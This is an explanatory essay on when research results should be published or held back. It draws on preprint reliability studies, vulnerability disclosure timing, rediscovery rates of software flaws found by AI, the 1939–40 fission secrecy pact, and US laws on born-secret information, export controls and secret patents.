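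Firms with wartime research contracts showed no such loss in citations. They could ask permission to share secret inventions with trusted companies, which may have helped the work continue. But they also had the government as a customer, so the comparison doesn't show how much the sharing helped.

The secrecy kept the inventions out of public view. Gross tracked new technical words from the titles of secret patents and found that their use in other patents and in books jumped only in 1945. This doesn't show that foreign engineers were equally uninformed, because spies could have obtained the information before it was published.

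### How reliable were COVID-19 preprints?

The pandemic tested the error-checking argument far harder than physics had. In *The evolving role of preprints in the dissemination of COVID-19 research*, Fraser, Brierley and colleagues (2021) counted more than 125,000 papers on COVID-19 released within ten months of the first confirmed case, including over 30,000 preprints. Doctors, ministers and journalists were reading the preprints before they had been peer reviewed.

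Most of the preprints that later appeared in a journal changed little before publication. Brierley, Nanni and colleagues (2022), in *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic*, compared the preprint and journal versions of papers from the first months of the pandemic. The conclusions in the abstract changed in 17.2% of the COVID-19 papers and 7.2% of the others, and most of these changes didn't alter the main message.

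Clinical trials can directly change how doctors treat people, so their preprints are worth examining separately. *Comparison of Preprint Postings of Randomized Clinical Trials on COVID-19* covered 152 trials posted as preprints in 2021, of which journals later published 119. The preprint and the journal article differed in their outcomes, analyses, results or conclusions for 65 of the 119, but the main conclusion changed in only two.

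That is only partly reassuring, because the comparison leaves out the 33 trials that hadn't reached a journal, and the worst ones may well be among them. Two versions can also agree and both be wrong, especially if the reviewers never saw the raw data.

Some errors came to light faster than others. At the end of January 2020, a preprint on bioRxiv reported an "uncanny" similarity between parts of the new coronavirus and HIV. Other scientists quickly explained online that the matching stretches were so short that they turn up in many organisms by chance, and its authors withdrew it within days. A journal would have needed longer than that just to find reviewers. But the claim had already fed rumours that somebody had engineered the virus, and the withdrawal did little to stop them.

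Another error took much longer to catch. In November 2020 a preprint on the archive Research Square reported that ivermectin, a drug against parasites, greatly reduced deaths from COVID-19. Other researchers included its figures in reviews of the evidence, and campaigners for the drug used those reviews. Anyone could have checked the paper, but hardly anyone did for eight months. The archive withdrew it in July 2021, after a student in London found copied text and patient records that seemed to be duplicates.

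Peer review did not guarantee reliable findings either. In June 2020 *The Lancet* retracted a study of the drug hydroxychloroquine about two weeks after publishing it, because its authors could no longer vouch for the data.

The same thing can happen outside medicine. In late 2024 a doctoral student at MIT posted a paper on arXiv reporting that scientists who used AI discovered 44% more new materials. A popular economics podcast cited the figure, and a leading journal invited the student to revise the paper for publication. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data. By then, neither the preprint's readers nor the journal's reviewers had stopped the claim from spreading.

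Public checking sometimes exposes a bad paper very quickly, but sometimes takes months. These cases don't show which is more common, because nobody knows how many wrong preprints are still online and unexamined.

### Credit and accountability

There is little direct evidence that preprints help authors get credit for being first, though scientists often mention this benefit. *Open science saves lives* lists it among the advantages of preprints, but none of the studies above tested whether posting early keeps an author from losing credit to a rival.

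No university or funder required physicists to use arXiv, yet for more than a decade before 2009, between 90% and 100% of the articles in the field's main journals were also posted there. Authors presumably thought they benefited from posting, and citations received before publication are one form of recognition. However, a preprint's date can't settle a dispute over who had an idea first, because it only proves who posted first.

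Accountability is also hard to measure. The physiology trial found extra visitors, but nobody followed them to see whether a patient questioned a treatment or a reporter challenged an official. The ivermectin case is probably the best example of accountability, since a student with no official role got a misleading medical claim withdrawn. But one success doesn't show how often this happens, and *Open science saves lives* points out that the volume of open research can make a journalist's job harder as well as easier.

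### The missing measurement

None of these studies measured misuse. They measured downloads, citations, papers, diagnostic tests and patents. Someone who uses a paper to break into a router doesn't cite it, and a study like the physiology trial would count a would-be attacker's download as a gain in reach. Gross came closest by checking whether secrecy kept inventions hidden, but did not estimate what an enemy would have done with them.

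Openness in high-energy physics, physiology and mouse genetics brought benefits with little obvious danger, because papers in those fields seldom contain anything a criminal could use immediately. Newcomers did much for mouse research, but the newcomers who use a dual-use result could include people who want to do harm, and cheaper access would help them for the same reason that it helped everyone else.

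## When does holding a result back reduce harm?

Holding a result back reduces harm if defenders use the extra time to protect themselves and attackers don't find the result on their own first. If either condition fails, the delay achieves less and can leave some people worse off than immediate publication would have.

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) splits the decision to publish into factors that an author can check one at a time. The framework covers only whether publishing a result would lead to more misuse or less. It leaves out the gains to science, so a paper that helps criminals a little may still be worth publishing.

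### What would attackers gain?

Publication matters less if attackers would get the knowledge anyway, either by working it out or by hearing it from one another. An author worried about foreign intelligence agencies may reasonably conclude that those agencies can do the research themselves. But Shevlane and Dafoe warn against thinking only of the most capable attackers, because a result that an intelligence agency already knows can still be very useful to a small criminal gang.

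Attackers must also be able to use what they read. Breaking into a router takes little skill once somebody has posted working code, whereas making a virus from a published method takes a laboratory and a lot of training. Publication therefore gives the most help to people in the middle, who can apply the result but could not discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range the "Goldilocks zone".

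Different parts of a result help different people. An original insight helps skilled groups that had nearly reached it themselves. Code helps people who couldn't have written it, and weights help people who couldn't afford to train the model. That is a good reason to set separate release terms for each part.

### What would defenders gain?

Defenders may already know the result too. Large technology companies such as Facebook employ many AI researchers, so they may be more likely than any attacker to make a relevant discovery on their own. Publication helps more when it brings in people who weren't working on the problem, but they can only help if a fix exists.

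Most software flaws can be fixed with a patch, a change to the code that removes the flaw. The maker often writes one within weeks, and many devices install it automatically. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and locksmiths accused him of being irresponsible. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole master-key system. Nuclear weapons are harder still to defend against, because the design of a centrifuge for enriching uranium doesn't help anyone build better shelters.

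A fix also has to reach the people who need it, which can be slow even for software. Simulint's *Vulnerability Exploitation Is Now the #1 Way Attackers Get In* reports that the more than 13,000 organisations in one analysis had fully repaired only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of flaws that attackers were already using. The median repair took 43 days.

Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, discussed flaws that programmers had fixed in the main copy of a program but not in a released version. These gaps used to be very hard to find and are now very easy to find, so a public fix can show attackers what to try on everyone who doesn't have it.

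### Does openness protect less in AI?

When OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 in 2019, critics borrowed two arguments from software security, that attackers could build their own copy and that defenders needed to study the threat. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that these arguments carried over, because AI can imitate people, and nobody can patch the habits that an imitator exploits. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to impersonate a company's chief executive over the phone. People recognise each other by voice, and giving that up would be a large sacrifice to stop an occasional fraud.

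Software that detects AI output is a common defence, but attackers can test their output against the detector and keep whatever it misses. Grover is a model that writes fake news articles, and its developers found that the articles their detector missed were harder to catch afterwards unless they retrained the detector on many of them. Screening phone calls for artificial voices could also require surveillance of ordinary conversations. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing would make security worse in "a significant fraction of cases", and more often in AI than in software.

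They were writing in 2020, mostly about AI that deceives people. Many of the results that developers now hold back are flaws that AI has found in software or ciphers. Defenders can repair these flaws, so software security is a fairer comparison for them than it was for GPT-2.

AI also helps defenders. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports on six open-source projects. They sent the reports privately to the people who maintain the code.

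But someone still has to check the reports. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations. In Stenberg (2026), *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, he described reports that are easy to generate, hard to process, and rarely include a fix. Assessing a report takes hours to days, while repairing the flaw is usually quick. AI seems to have eased the shortage of people looking for flaws but worsened the shortage of people who can judge the reports.

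A published technique for finding flaws in any router is also harder to defend against than a single published flaw. It gives every manufacturer a long list of repairs, while an attacker needs only one flaw that nobody has fixed yet. So Shevlane and Dafoe's doubts apply to some AI results about software as well. Better tools for repairing code also don't protect an employee from a caller who impersonates their boss.

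### A simple timing model

Three quantities are enough to estimate the timing roughly. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the router's flaw is in a chip, so owners have to replace the whole device.

- P is the time defenders need to fix the weakness once they know about it.
- T is the planned delay before publication.
- D is the time until an attacker independently rediscovers the weakness.

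Exposure is the number of months in which an attacker knows about the flaw and defenders haven't finished fixing it. If the group publishes immediately, everyone learns of the flaw on the same day, so the exposure is the full repair time, P. If the group warns defenders privately and then waits, the exposure is max(0, P − min(T, D)), because defenders start work at once and keep their head start until publication or rediscovery, whichever comes first. Secrecy without a warning only postpones an exposure of P, because nobody has begun repairs when the secret gets out.

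With P and T both at 18 months, the results are:

| What the group does | Exposure if D is 6 months | Exposure if D is 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes immediately | 18 months | 18 months |
| Warns defenders, publishes after 18 months | 12 months | 0 |
| Warns nobody, publishes after 18 months | 18 months, starting in month 6 | 18 months, starting in month 18 |

The same private warning can therefore prevent all of the exposure or only a third of it, depending on when an attacker finds the flaw. The group cannot control that timing and may never learn it.

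The bottom row understates the exposure that secrecy can cause, because it assumes that defenders hear about the weakness as soon as an attacker finds it. An attacker who finds it in month 6 and keeps quiet can use it until the paper comes out in month 18, and then for another 18 months while owners replace their routers. The exposure then lasts 30 months, much longer than if the group had published immediately.

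However, the model accounts for how long exposure lasts but not for how many attackers know the result. Publication informs all of them, while a rediscovery may inform only one gang, which could easily do less damage in twelve months than all attackers together.

### Defenders whom the warning misses

A private warning may not reach everyone. A router manufacturer can write to the big companies that bought its routers, but it probably has no address for a café that bought one second-hand.

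The café is in the same position as if the group had warned nobody. If D is 24 months, the café is exposed for 18 months, as long as under immediate publication, but the exposure starts later. If D is six months and the attacker keeps quiet, it is exposed for 30 months.

Suppose the warning misses a quarter of owners. When D is 24 months, the average exposure is 4.5 months, still far below the 18 months under immediate publication. When D is six months and the attacker keeps quiet, the average is 16.5 months (three quarters of owners are exposed for 12 months and one quarter for 30). If the warning misses a third of owners in this second case, the average reaches 18 months and the delay gains nothing overall. If it misses more than a third, immediate publication is better.

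Warning more people is the obvious remedy, but each of them might leak something, and an attacker may not need much information. Madhavapeddy (2026), in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, described fixing a flaw in software for running websites. Minutes after he posted the repair for public review, he saw strangers probing his own server for that flaw. He then found that his AI agents could work out the attack from only a rough idea of what the flaw was.

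So a wider warning, or even a public statement that a secret weakness exists, could shorten D. If it cut D from 24 months to six, owners who had received the warning would be exposed for 12 months instead of not at all.

### Does publication speed up repairs?

P is fixed in the model, but publication pressures whoever has to fix the problem. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) found in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* that disclosing a flaw raised the chance of a patch at any given moment by nearly two and a half times.

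If publication accelerated the router replacement that much, P would fall from 18 months to about seven, so immediate publication would leave routers exposed for about seven months. A private warning would leave them exposed for 12 months if an attacker quietly rediscovered the flaw after six, so immediate publication would be better. The warning would still be better if rediscovery took 24 months.

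That probably exaggerates the benefit. Arora and colleagues measured when companies released patches, which owners still had to install. Publishing a paper on an open archive also won't make a factory build routers two and a half times as fast. The pressure should matter most when the fix is easy and the company hasn't bothered to make it.

Who sends the warning may also matter. Companies responded more slowly to flaws that were not disclosed through CERT, a centre that coordinates reports of security problems. A doctoral student might do better to warn a manufacturer through an organisation it already takes seriously than to email it directly.

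### How soon does somebody else find it?

Two studies from 2017 give quite different impressions of how often other people find a flaw that someone is keeping secret. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Ablon and the research institute RAND, analyzed 207 exploits (working ways of using a flaw) from a private research group, covering 2002 to 2016. Other people found and disclosed 5.7% of the group's secret flaws in a typical year, and 0.87% in a typical 90 days. The average flaw was expected to stay secret for 6.9 years. At 5.7% a year, a flaw held back for 18 months would have a more than 90% chance of staying secret.

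Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, looked for duplicates among more than 2,600 software flaws and found that two or more people had independently reported 12.7% of them. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser and 21.9% for Android phones. For those two products, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. Rediscovery can also come quickly after years without a report. Two teams found the Heartbleed flaw within days of each other, after it had been in widely used encryption software for three years.

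The studies' results probably differ largely because they counted flaws found by different groups. Many people search Chrome for flaws and report what they find, while a group that keeps exploits secret has good reason to prefer flaws that others are likely to miss. Neither study directly measured how often an attacker finds a flaw and keeps it secret, which is the D that matters most. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* makes this objection to the RAND figures.

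Both studies also predate capable language models, which have probably shortened D for any flaw a model can find. Lang (2026), an engineer at the software company Red Hat, reported in April that independent groups using language models were finding the same flaws during the embargo, the agreed period of silence before publication. Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, estimated that "maybe a third" of valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, were reported more than once.

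A later experiment seems to contradict them. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the security company Echo had three leading models search the same three open-source projects. The models found 121 distinct potential issues. Only one issue appeared on all three models' lists, 20 appeared on two, and the other 100 appeared on just one.

But the overlap is larger when measured as the share of one model's findings that another model also found. The three models' lists have 143 entries in total, and 43 of them (30%) also appear on at least one other list. So if you had run one of the models and kept its findings secret, the other two would have found 30% of them on average. Real attackers can use more models and run them repeatedly. However, some of the 121 distinct findings may not be real flaws, so the experiment gives only a rough idea of the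 risk.

Valsorda (2026) concluded in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* that embargoes matter much less than they used to, because attackers can ask their own models. Valsorda once led the security team for the programming language Go and had long taught its new members to treat confidential reports as special. Fox (2026) replied for Red Hat in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* that AI's speed doesn't remove the need for a process based on human trust.

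Bagnall gives a more practical reason to keep coordinating, which is that language models also make it easier to turn a patch into an attack, so it has become more important for everyone to install the patch at the same time. This is compatible with much of what Valsorda says, because long embargoes can lose their value while short ones, just long enough to get a patch ready everywhere, become more useful.

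Results that only the best closed models can find may stay secret for longer, but probably not for many years, since Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models trail by less than a year. If an attacker had to wait a year for an open-weight model to catch up, D would be 12 months. In the router example, a private warning would then leave six months of exposure. D could be longer, because the attacker still has to search in the right place, or shorter if somebody misuses a closed model.

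### How many published flaws do attackers use?

Attackers never use most of the flaws available to them, so exposure doesn't always lead to harm. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites one count of 97,664 flaws published in 2026 by 14 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. The security company VulnCheck puts the share of flaws that attackers use at about 1.4%.

Flaws that AI finds don't seem more dangerous than others. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, traced 1,061 of them for VulnCheck, including some from Anthropic's Project Glasswing, and found that attackers had used 14, or 1.3%. Overall, attackers used about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, about as many as in earlier years, although far more flaws were available.

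The number of flaws that attackers use is still rising. Hinton's *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (2026) reports that researchers at Cisco Talos, a security group, found a 105% increase in published flaws in a year and a 37% increase in additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) gives a more recent count of 324 additions to the same list by 27 November, compared with 224 in 2025.

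Garrity argues that giving defenders access to advanced models currently helps them more than it helps attackers. The figures are consistent with that, but it is too early to be confident, because evidence of an attack often appears months after publication. The median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of its use in an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026.

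The 1.4% is also an average over tens of thousands of flaws, many of them minor, so we can't infer much from it about a serious one. If a flaw let a stranger take over a popular router over the internet, attackers would probably try it as soon as they heard of it.

### Why do people still disagree?

*Information Hazards*, a 2011 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, supplied much of the vocabulary for the cautious side. It defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or help somebody to cause it. Some of the hazards Bostrom lists are easy to overlook. A general idea can be dangerous without any details, as Madhavapeddy found. Drawing attention to a fact can be dangerous even when the fact is already public, because it helps attackers decide where to spend their time.

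Sceptics can answer that this definition covers a great deal of ordinary knowledge, including street maps, which help burglars. An author can't judge how big a risk is just from knowing that something counts as an information hazard. Ignorance can be dangerous too, since people who don't know about the router flaw won't disconnect their routers. Bostrom's categories are more useful as a checklist of what could go wrong than as a reason to withhold any particular paper.

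Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, looked at what the two camps believe. They thought that much of the disagreement came down to beliefs about three things:

1. The camps fear different risks. One side worries most about misuse, and the other worries that restriction will concentrate control of AI in a few wealthy research groups and countries.
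2. They disagree about whether withholding works. Somebody else may release the same thing anyway, but a delay may still give defenders time to prepare.
3. They have different expectations of the future. If much more dangerous systems are coming soon, it makes sense to develop careful habits before anyone strictly needs them.

Evidence on P and D can help with the second disagreement. The third is mostly out of date, because dangerous systems were largely a forecast in 2019, but Anthropic and OpenAI now have real cryptographic weaknesses to withhold.

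The question of trust is harder to settle with data. A company that withholds a result may be protecting the public, its lead over competitors, or both, and outsiders who can't see the result have trouble telling which. Two people could agree on every number in the timing model and still disagree about whether to trust the company with the decision. Whittlestone and Ovadya propose building institutions to oversee such decisions, so that laboratories can't use the risk of misuse as an excuse for keeping their advances to themselves.

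The marginal-risk argument is that only the harm a publication adds should count. If attackers can already do something with the tools they have, the damage shouldn't be attributed to a new paper that explains it again. This is a sensible correction to risk assessments that list what a criminal could do with a paper but leave out what the same criminal could do without it. Two master's students made a version of the argument in 2019, when they rebuilt GPT-2 to show that holding it back was futile.

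Shevlane and Dafoe agree that it matters whether attackers could find the result for themselves. But they don't think authors should excuse publication by saying that other researchers will soon publish the same thing, or that the paper adds little to what is already public. They think each author should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

If an attack takes ten steps and ten papers each explain a different step, every author can truthfully say that their paper adds only a tenth of what an attacker needs, even though the papers together provide all of it.

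An author can't control what the rest of the field publishes. If a rival is going to post the same result next week, an author who holds it back loses the credit for being first and protects people for only a week. A rule for the whole field works only if nearly everybody follows it. That is conceivable when only a handful of laboratories have models that can produce the result, but much less so once thousands of people can produce it with a model they downloaded.

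## Can a government keep a discovery out of print?

A government can keep a discovery out of print for a few years if only a few groups have made it and they cooperate. Governments have had much less success stopping people who worked something out for themselves and want to publish it. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, which has tried voluntary silence, a law that makes some facts secret automatically, secret patents and export licences.

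### The pact that failed

In 1939 a few physicists tried to get their colleagues in the democracies to keep quiet about splitting uranium, in case the Nazis built a bomb. The idea came from Leo Szilard, an unemployed Hungarian refugee in New York. Since 1933 he had worried about a chain reaction, in which splitting one atom releases particles called neutrons that go on to split others, and in January 1939 he heard that scientists had split uranium. When he proposed keeping quiet, Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!", according to Weart's 1976 history, *Scientists with a secret*.

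In February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was working on the same problem. He told Joliot to expect a cable if the Americans agreed on anything. No cable came for weeks, so the French assumed he had dropped the idea. In March they published their finding that uranium releases neutrons when it splits, which Fermi and Szilard had also found independently.

A chain reaction would work only if each split released enough neutrons, and nobody had yet published the number, so there was still something to hide. On 31 March Szilard's friends cabled Paris with a plan. Authors would still send papers to journals to prove who was first, but the journals would delay printing them. Manuscripts would go only to cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. The Columbia group had already asked *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, to hold its papers,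 and leading British physicists backed the plan.

Joliot decided to publish anyway, and on 22 April *Nature* printed his team's estimate of the number of neutrons released per fission. He disliked secrecy in principle and doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact which, as far as he knew, two refugees were promoting on their own. If rivals published first, his team might lose the credit and the money to develop nuclear power, and private copies would probably reach Germany and the Soviet Union even without publication. A mistaken press release had also led him to believe that Americans had already announced the key result. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's 1945 account, instead attributes his decision to a letter sent to *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined the pact.

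Joliot's doubts were reasonable, but the paper led scientists in Britain and Germany to warn their governments, and both countries began official research.

### The committee that worked

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, the splitting of atoms, but American journals continued to print papers on it. In June 1940 *Physical Review* published a paper from Berkeley that described a step towards making plutonium, which can fuel a bomb. Its authors hadn't seen the connection to a bomb, but scientists as far away as Britain had, and they protested.

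Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then wrote to journal editors and asked them to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee reviewed the papers by post, cleared the harmless ones and showed the rest only to a limited group. Breit expected the withheld papers to be published eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission. The government took no part, though at a meeting that April an admiral had suggested that the scientists could censor themselves if they thought it necessary.

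The voluntary withholding of fission papers in 1940 worked partly because Germany was overrunning France, so few physicists still needed persuading. It also helped that nearly every important American physics paper went through one editor, John Tate of *Physical Review*. Authors can now post papers themselves, so no editor is in that position.

The clearest gain from secrecy came from Fermi's 1940 measurement showing that carbon would work well in a nuclear reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold it, but gave way when a senior colleague asked. German scientists measured carbon incorrectly and switched to a material they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. That is speculation, but the case illustrates how a delay can help even when defenders have nothing to repair, because the United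 States used the time to build a bomb first.

In 1946 Tate sent 18 withheld papers and letters to press, including two from 1941 on the discovery of plutonium, according to *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (APS News, 2024). Edward Condon, president of the American Physical Society, had told him that waiting any longer "would do actual harm" to research. Richard Tolman, who had chaired the bomb project's declassification committee, advised Tate that an editor had no legal duty to consult anyone, although a prudent one would. The discoverers eventually got credit for their work, and two of them shared the 1951 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

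### What the silence gave away

In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov discovered that uranium sometimes splits by itself. When he later looked for new work on nuclear physics in American journals, he found none and concluded that the Americans had a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin, urging him to start a Soviet one.

A 1995 review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books expresses doubt that the letter would have been enough on its own. Soviet spies had also obtained a British report concluding that a bomb was feasible. They later supplied a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. Censoring journals kept the details from readers but couldn't stop spies, and at least one careful reader inferred from the censorship that there was something to look for.

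An AI company could send the same signal if it suddenly stopped publishing on a subject it had covered regularly. It might hide the change by continuing to publish harmless papers on the subject, though a specialist may still notice what is missing.

### Secret from birth

In October 1945 President Truman urged Congress to restrict atomic research, conceding that this "may seem drastic and far-reaching", according to Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*. The Atomic Energy Act followed in 1946. It created a category called Restricted Data, which in the 1954 version of the law covers all data on three subjects:

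- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons
- the production of special nuclear material, such as plutonium
- the use of that material to produce energy.

Information on these subjects is secret from the moment someone creates it, unless the government has released it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" or "born classified". Goodale (1979) explained in *‘Born Classified’* that the government doesn't have to show that anyone classified the information or leaked it. In principle, someone could create an atomic secret through their own work in a public library.

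A court considered the theory in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer with no security clearance, had written an article for *The Progressive*, a political magazine, on how a hydrogen bomb works. He wanted to show that ordinary citizens could understand nuclear weapons and debate them. The government sued to stop publication, and Judge Robert Warren granted an injunction that March.

Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, accepted that the magazine's article probably wasn't a do-it-yourself guide to the hydrogen bomb. But only five countries had the bomb, and the article might help a medium-sized country avoid some "blind alleys" in developing one. He gave most weight to the "disparity of risk": a mistaken ban could be corrected later, but mistakenly allowing publication could lead to nuclear war. He also saw no reason the public needed technical details to debate nuclear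 policy.

The physicist Hans Bethe had told the court that the article's main ideas weren't in the public literature. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory then wrote to a senator, listing published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified the letter, but seven newspapers printed it, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*. A private citizen, Charles Hansen, described the secret in another letter, which a newspaper also printed. The government dropped its case, an appeals court lifted the injunction, and the magazine published the article in November.

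The law delayed the article by about eight months and made it famous. *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, published in Physics Today, raises the possibility that the government itself leaked the secret by trying to suppress it. No appeals court ever decided whether the born-secret rule is constitutional.

Warren's argument about irreversible harm is serious, and it applies to any result that could help someone kill on a large scale. But it could justify suppressing almost anything if nobody asks how likely the harm is and how much of the information is already public. Bethe's evidence suggests that even a great expert can misjudge how much is already public.

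### How much was already in the library?

In 1964 Lawrence Livermore, a US weapons laboratory, asked two young physicists to design a nuclear weapon using only public sources. A third joined later, and by 1967 they had a complete design. The project was called the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown next country to get the bomb. One of the physicists later recalled a senior colleague telling them that the design would have produced an impressive explosion.

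The historian Alex Wellerstein doubts that the experiment proves much, as he explains in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (2012). Officials had blacked out most of the report, and the surviving lines from the laboratory's reviewers suggest that the physicists were overconfident. He found no good evidence that the design would have worked.

The National Security Archive (2025), a research group at George Washington University, has since published records that weaken that objection. The senior colleague, James Frank, had introduced official briefings on the experiment by calling it a success, and a State Department notice described the design as workable. Neither document gives the calculations, so outsiders still have to take the laboratory's word that the design would work.

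A country with a good bomb design still needed plutonium. The project's report put the cost of a typical plutonium facility at $60 million, plus about $10 million a year to run it. Frank also doubted that just any three physicists could have produced the design, since these were in the top quarter of American PhDs. Open literature had made the design easier to work out, but making the plutonium was the most expensive step, and an attack on a router has no comparable requirement.

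The law treated the physicists' work as secret even though they had built it from public sources. That could matter for language models, which are very good at collecting and combining facts from thousands of papers.

### Classified or unrestricted

By the early 1980s, US officials were worried that the Soviet Union was getting military technology from American universities. A National Academy of Sciences panel, chaired by the former Cornell president Dale Corson, investigated in 1982. It found that a lot of technology had reached the Soviet Union, but little of it through universities or open scientific communication.

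The Corson panel wanted most university research to remain unrestricted. It proposed limited controls, short of classification, for a small grey area. To fall in that area, a technology had to move quickly from science to application, have direct military uses or involve production techniques, and offer the Soviet Union a significant benefit soon. The fourth condition was that the United States, or allies with equally good controls, had to be the only source. Some of today's AI results would probably meet the first three conditions, with another rival in place of the Soviet Union, but few would meet the fourth for long.

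President Reagan's directive NSDD-189, the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), covers federally funded fundamental research, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. An agency must decide whether to classify such research before funding it. The agency can't restrict research it leaves unclassified, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

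Scientists generally welcomed this, but one article from the time, *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, warned of a loophole. Some restrictions returned after the attacks of September 2001. In 2008 the Defense Department told its agencies to stop imposing them on unclassified fundamental research, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Renounces Security Restrictions on Unclassified Research*.

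The advantage of this rule is that a researcher knows before she starts whether her results can be restricted. But an agency can't always predict which harmless-looking grant will produce a dangerous result.

### When is publishing an export?

Export controls cover information as well as goods. Under the US Commerce Department's rules, emailing controlled technical information to a colleague abroad or showing it to a foreign colleague in the United States can require a licence. But the rules don't apply to most information that is already public, including papers on a freely accessible website, or to fundamental research that its authors intend to publish.

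A laboratory that posts a result for everyone therefore usually needs no licence, but gated release of the same result to ten vetted experts may require one if some of them are foreign. Researchers also lose the exemption for fundamental research if they accept limits on publication for commercial or national security reasons. Coordinated disclosure is partly exempt, because the controls on hacking technology do not cover information that people exchange to report or fix a flaw. The student with the router paper could still warn a manufacturer in another country.

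In the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption software as a weapon under its export rules. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, but officials told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995. A district court agreed that source code, the text a programmer writes, is speech that the First Amendment protects. In 1999 a panel of appeals judges ruled 2–1 that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional restraint on publication.

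The full appeals court then withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place because the government relaxed its rules in January 2000. *Bernstein* therefore left no binding appeals ruling, although people often cite it as settling that code is speech. In 2000, another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not decide whether the export rules violated that protection.

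The European Union's dual-use regulation also exempts public information and "basic scientific research", which it defines as work that mainly seeks new knowledge of fundamental principles and is not directed primarily at a practical aim. The American exemption can cover applied research too, as long as the researchers are free to publish it.

If a European group's work has a practical aim, a national authority may therefore argue that the group needs a licence to send its manuscript to a foreign journal, as the Dutch government did with a paper on bird flu. The exemption for public information applies once the paper is public, but the group has to send the manuscript before then. Member states issue the licences, so whether a group needs one can depend on the country.

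### Secret patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government keep issuing secrecy orders on patent applications in peacetime. If the head of an interested agency believes that disclosure would harm national security, the patent office must issue the order. Each order lasts up to a year, but agencies can renew it. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) found that no court had ever reviewed whether an order was justified.

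At the end of fiscal 2025, 6,543 secrecy orders were in force, according to the interview *Your patent sucks*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* reports that the government imposed 45 new orders in fiscal 2020 and 356 in fiscal 2024, and that the Navy and Air Force requested 79% of the 2024 orders. From 2020 to 2024, about one in nine new orders applied to a private inventor whose work the government had no stake in.

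Gross's study of wartime secrecy orders found that secrecy can delay later inventions, but most researchers can easily avoid the Invention Secrecy Act by not applying for a patent. The House committee complained that private inventors had to choose between publishing without owning the invention and applying at the risk of a secrecy order. That choice is hard for inventors who hope to sell their work, but researchers who already planned to post a paper for free lose little by not seeking a patent.

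### Could any of this stop an AI laboratory?

Suppose a private American laboratory, with no government money, wants to post a dangerous result on arXiv.

| Power | What brings it into play | Could it stop the paper? |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | The government owns, produced or controls the information | Not unless the lab works for the government or used its secrets |
| Atomic Energy Act | The subject is nuclear weapons or materials | Yes, even if every source was public |
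| Invention Secrecy Act | Someone applies for a patent | Only if the lab applies |
| Export controls | Controlled information goes abroad or to a foreign national | Usually not, because publication is exempt |

NSDD-189 doesn't protect the laboratory's work, because it covers only federally funded research. But without a government stake in the work, officials generally can't classify it either. The United States has no born-secret rule for results on software or biology. Officials could still ask a court for an injunction, but Warren stressed that the government had a specific statute to rely on in the *Progressive* case. The government lost in 1971 when it tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

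The law on model weights is less certain. Programmers read and write source code to exchange ideas, which is much of the reason courts have treated it as speech. Nobody reads billions of weights that way, so a judge could decide that they are more like a machine than like speech. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but it exempted published weights. The department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. If officials issued a new rule without the exemption, they would probably face the First Amendment argument that Bernstein's case left unresolved.

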